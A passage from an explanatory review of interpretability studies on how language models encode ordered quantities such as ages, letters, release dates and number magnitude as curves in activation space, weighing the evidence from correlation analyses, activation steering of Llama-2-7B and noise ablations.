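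Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances along the spline correlate almost perfectly with distances along a matching curve of output probabilities (0.999 for both letters and ages). For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were only 0.71 and 0.36. But randomly scattered points joined in numerical order would also give a correlation close to 1, because the length of the path between two points grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them.

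The reverse search is more convincing because it targeted the outputs instead of the activation spline. But the researchers made a match easier by confining the search to 32 principal components and ignoring departures from the spline in directions where the spline hardly extends. Even so, the match for ages was only 0.47.

### Steering release dates

Modell tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the recovered curve for release dates. For 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, he added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title. He then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the work with a year within two years of the target.

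The edits had some success, though it varied considerably with the target year. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, became much less effective after layer 15, and had no effect from about layer 20 onwards. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a valid year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

These results show that the directions Modell found influence the model's answers. They are weaker evidence about the curve's shape, because multiplying its vectors by 100 takes the activations far outside their normal range, and Modell did not compare the curve with a straight line. But if the timeline were straight and evenly spaced, the vectors for years near the average date would be almost zero, and adding them would leave the work's original date in place. Any success in steering towards those years would therefore depend on the curve's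 bends.

A network can also use a set of directions without depending on the exact shape of the encoding within them. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the directions their method had found, and the model's answers became less accurate even when they added noise to only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model needs information in those directions, but noise would disrupt a straight encoding as well as a circular one.

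Conversely, an encoding can have a clear shape and still respond little to steering. When Cacioli pushed activations along a magnitude direction, the effect on number comparisons was 4.1 times that of random directions in early layers, but only 1.2 times in later layers, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest. The later layers may no longer use the magnitude for the comparison, or pushing in a straight line may have moved the activations off a curve that those layers do use.
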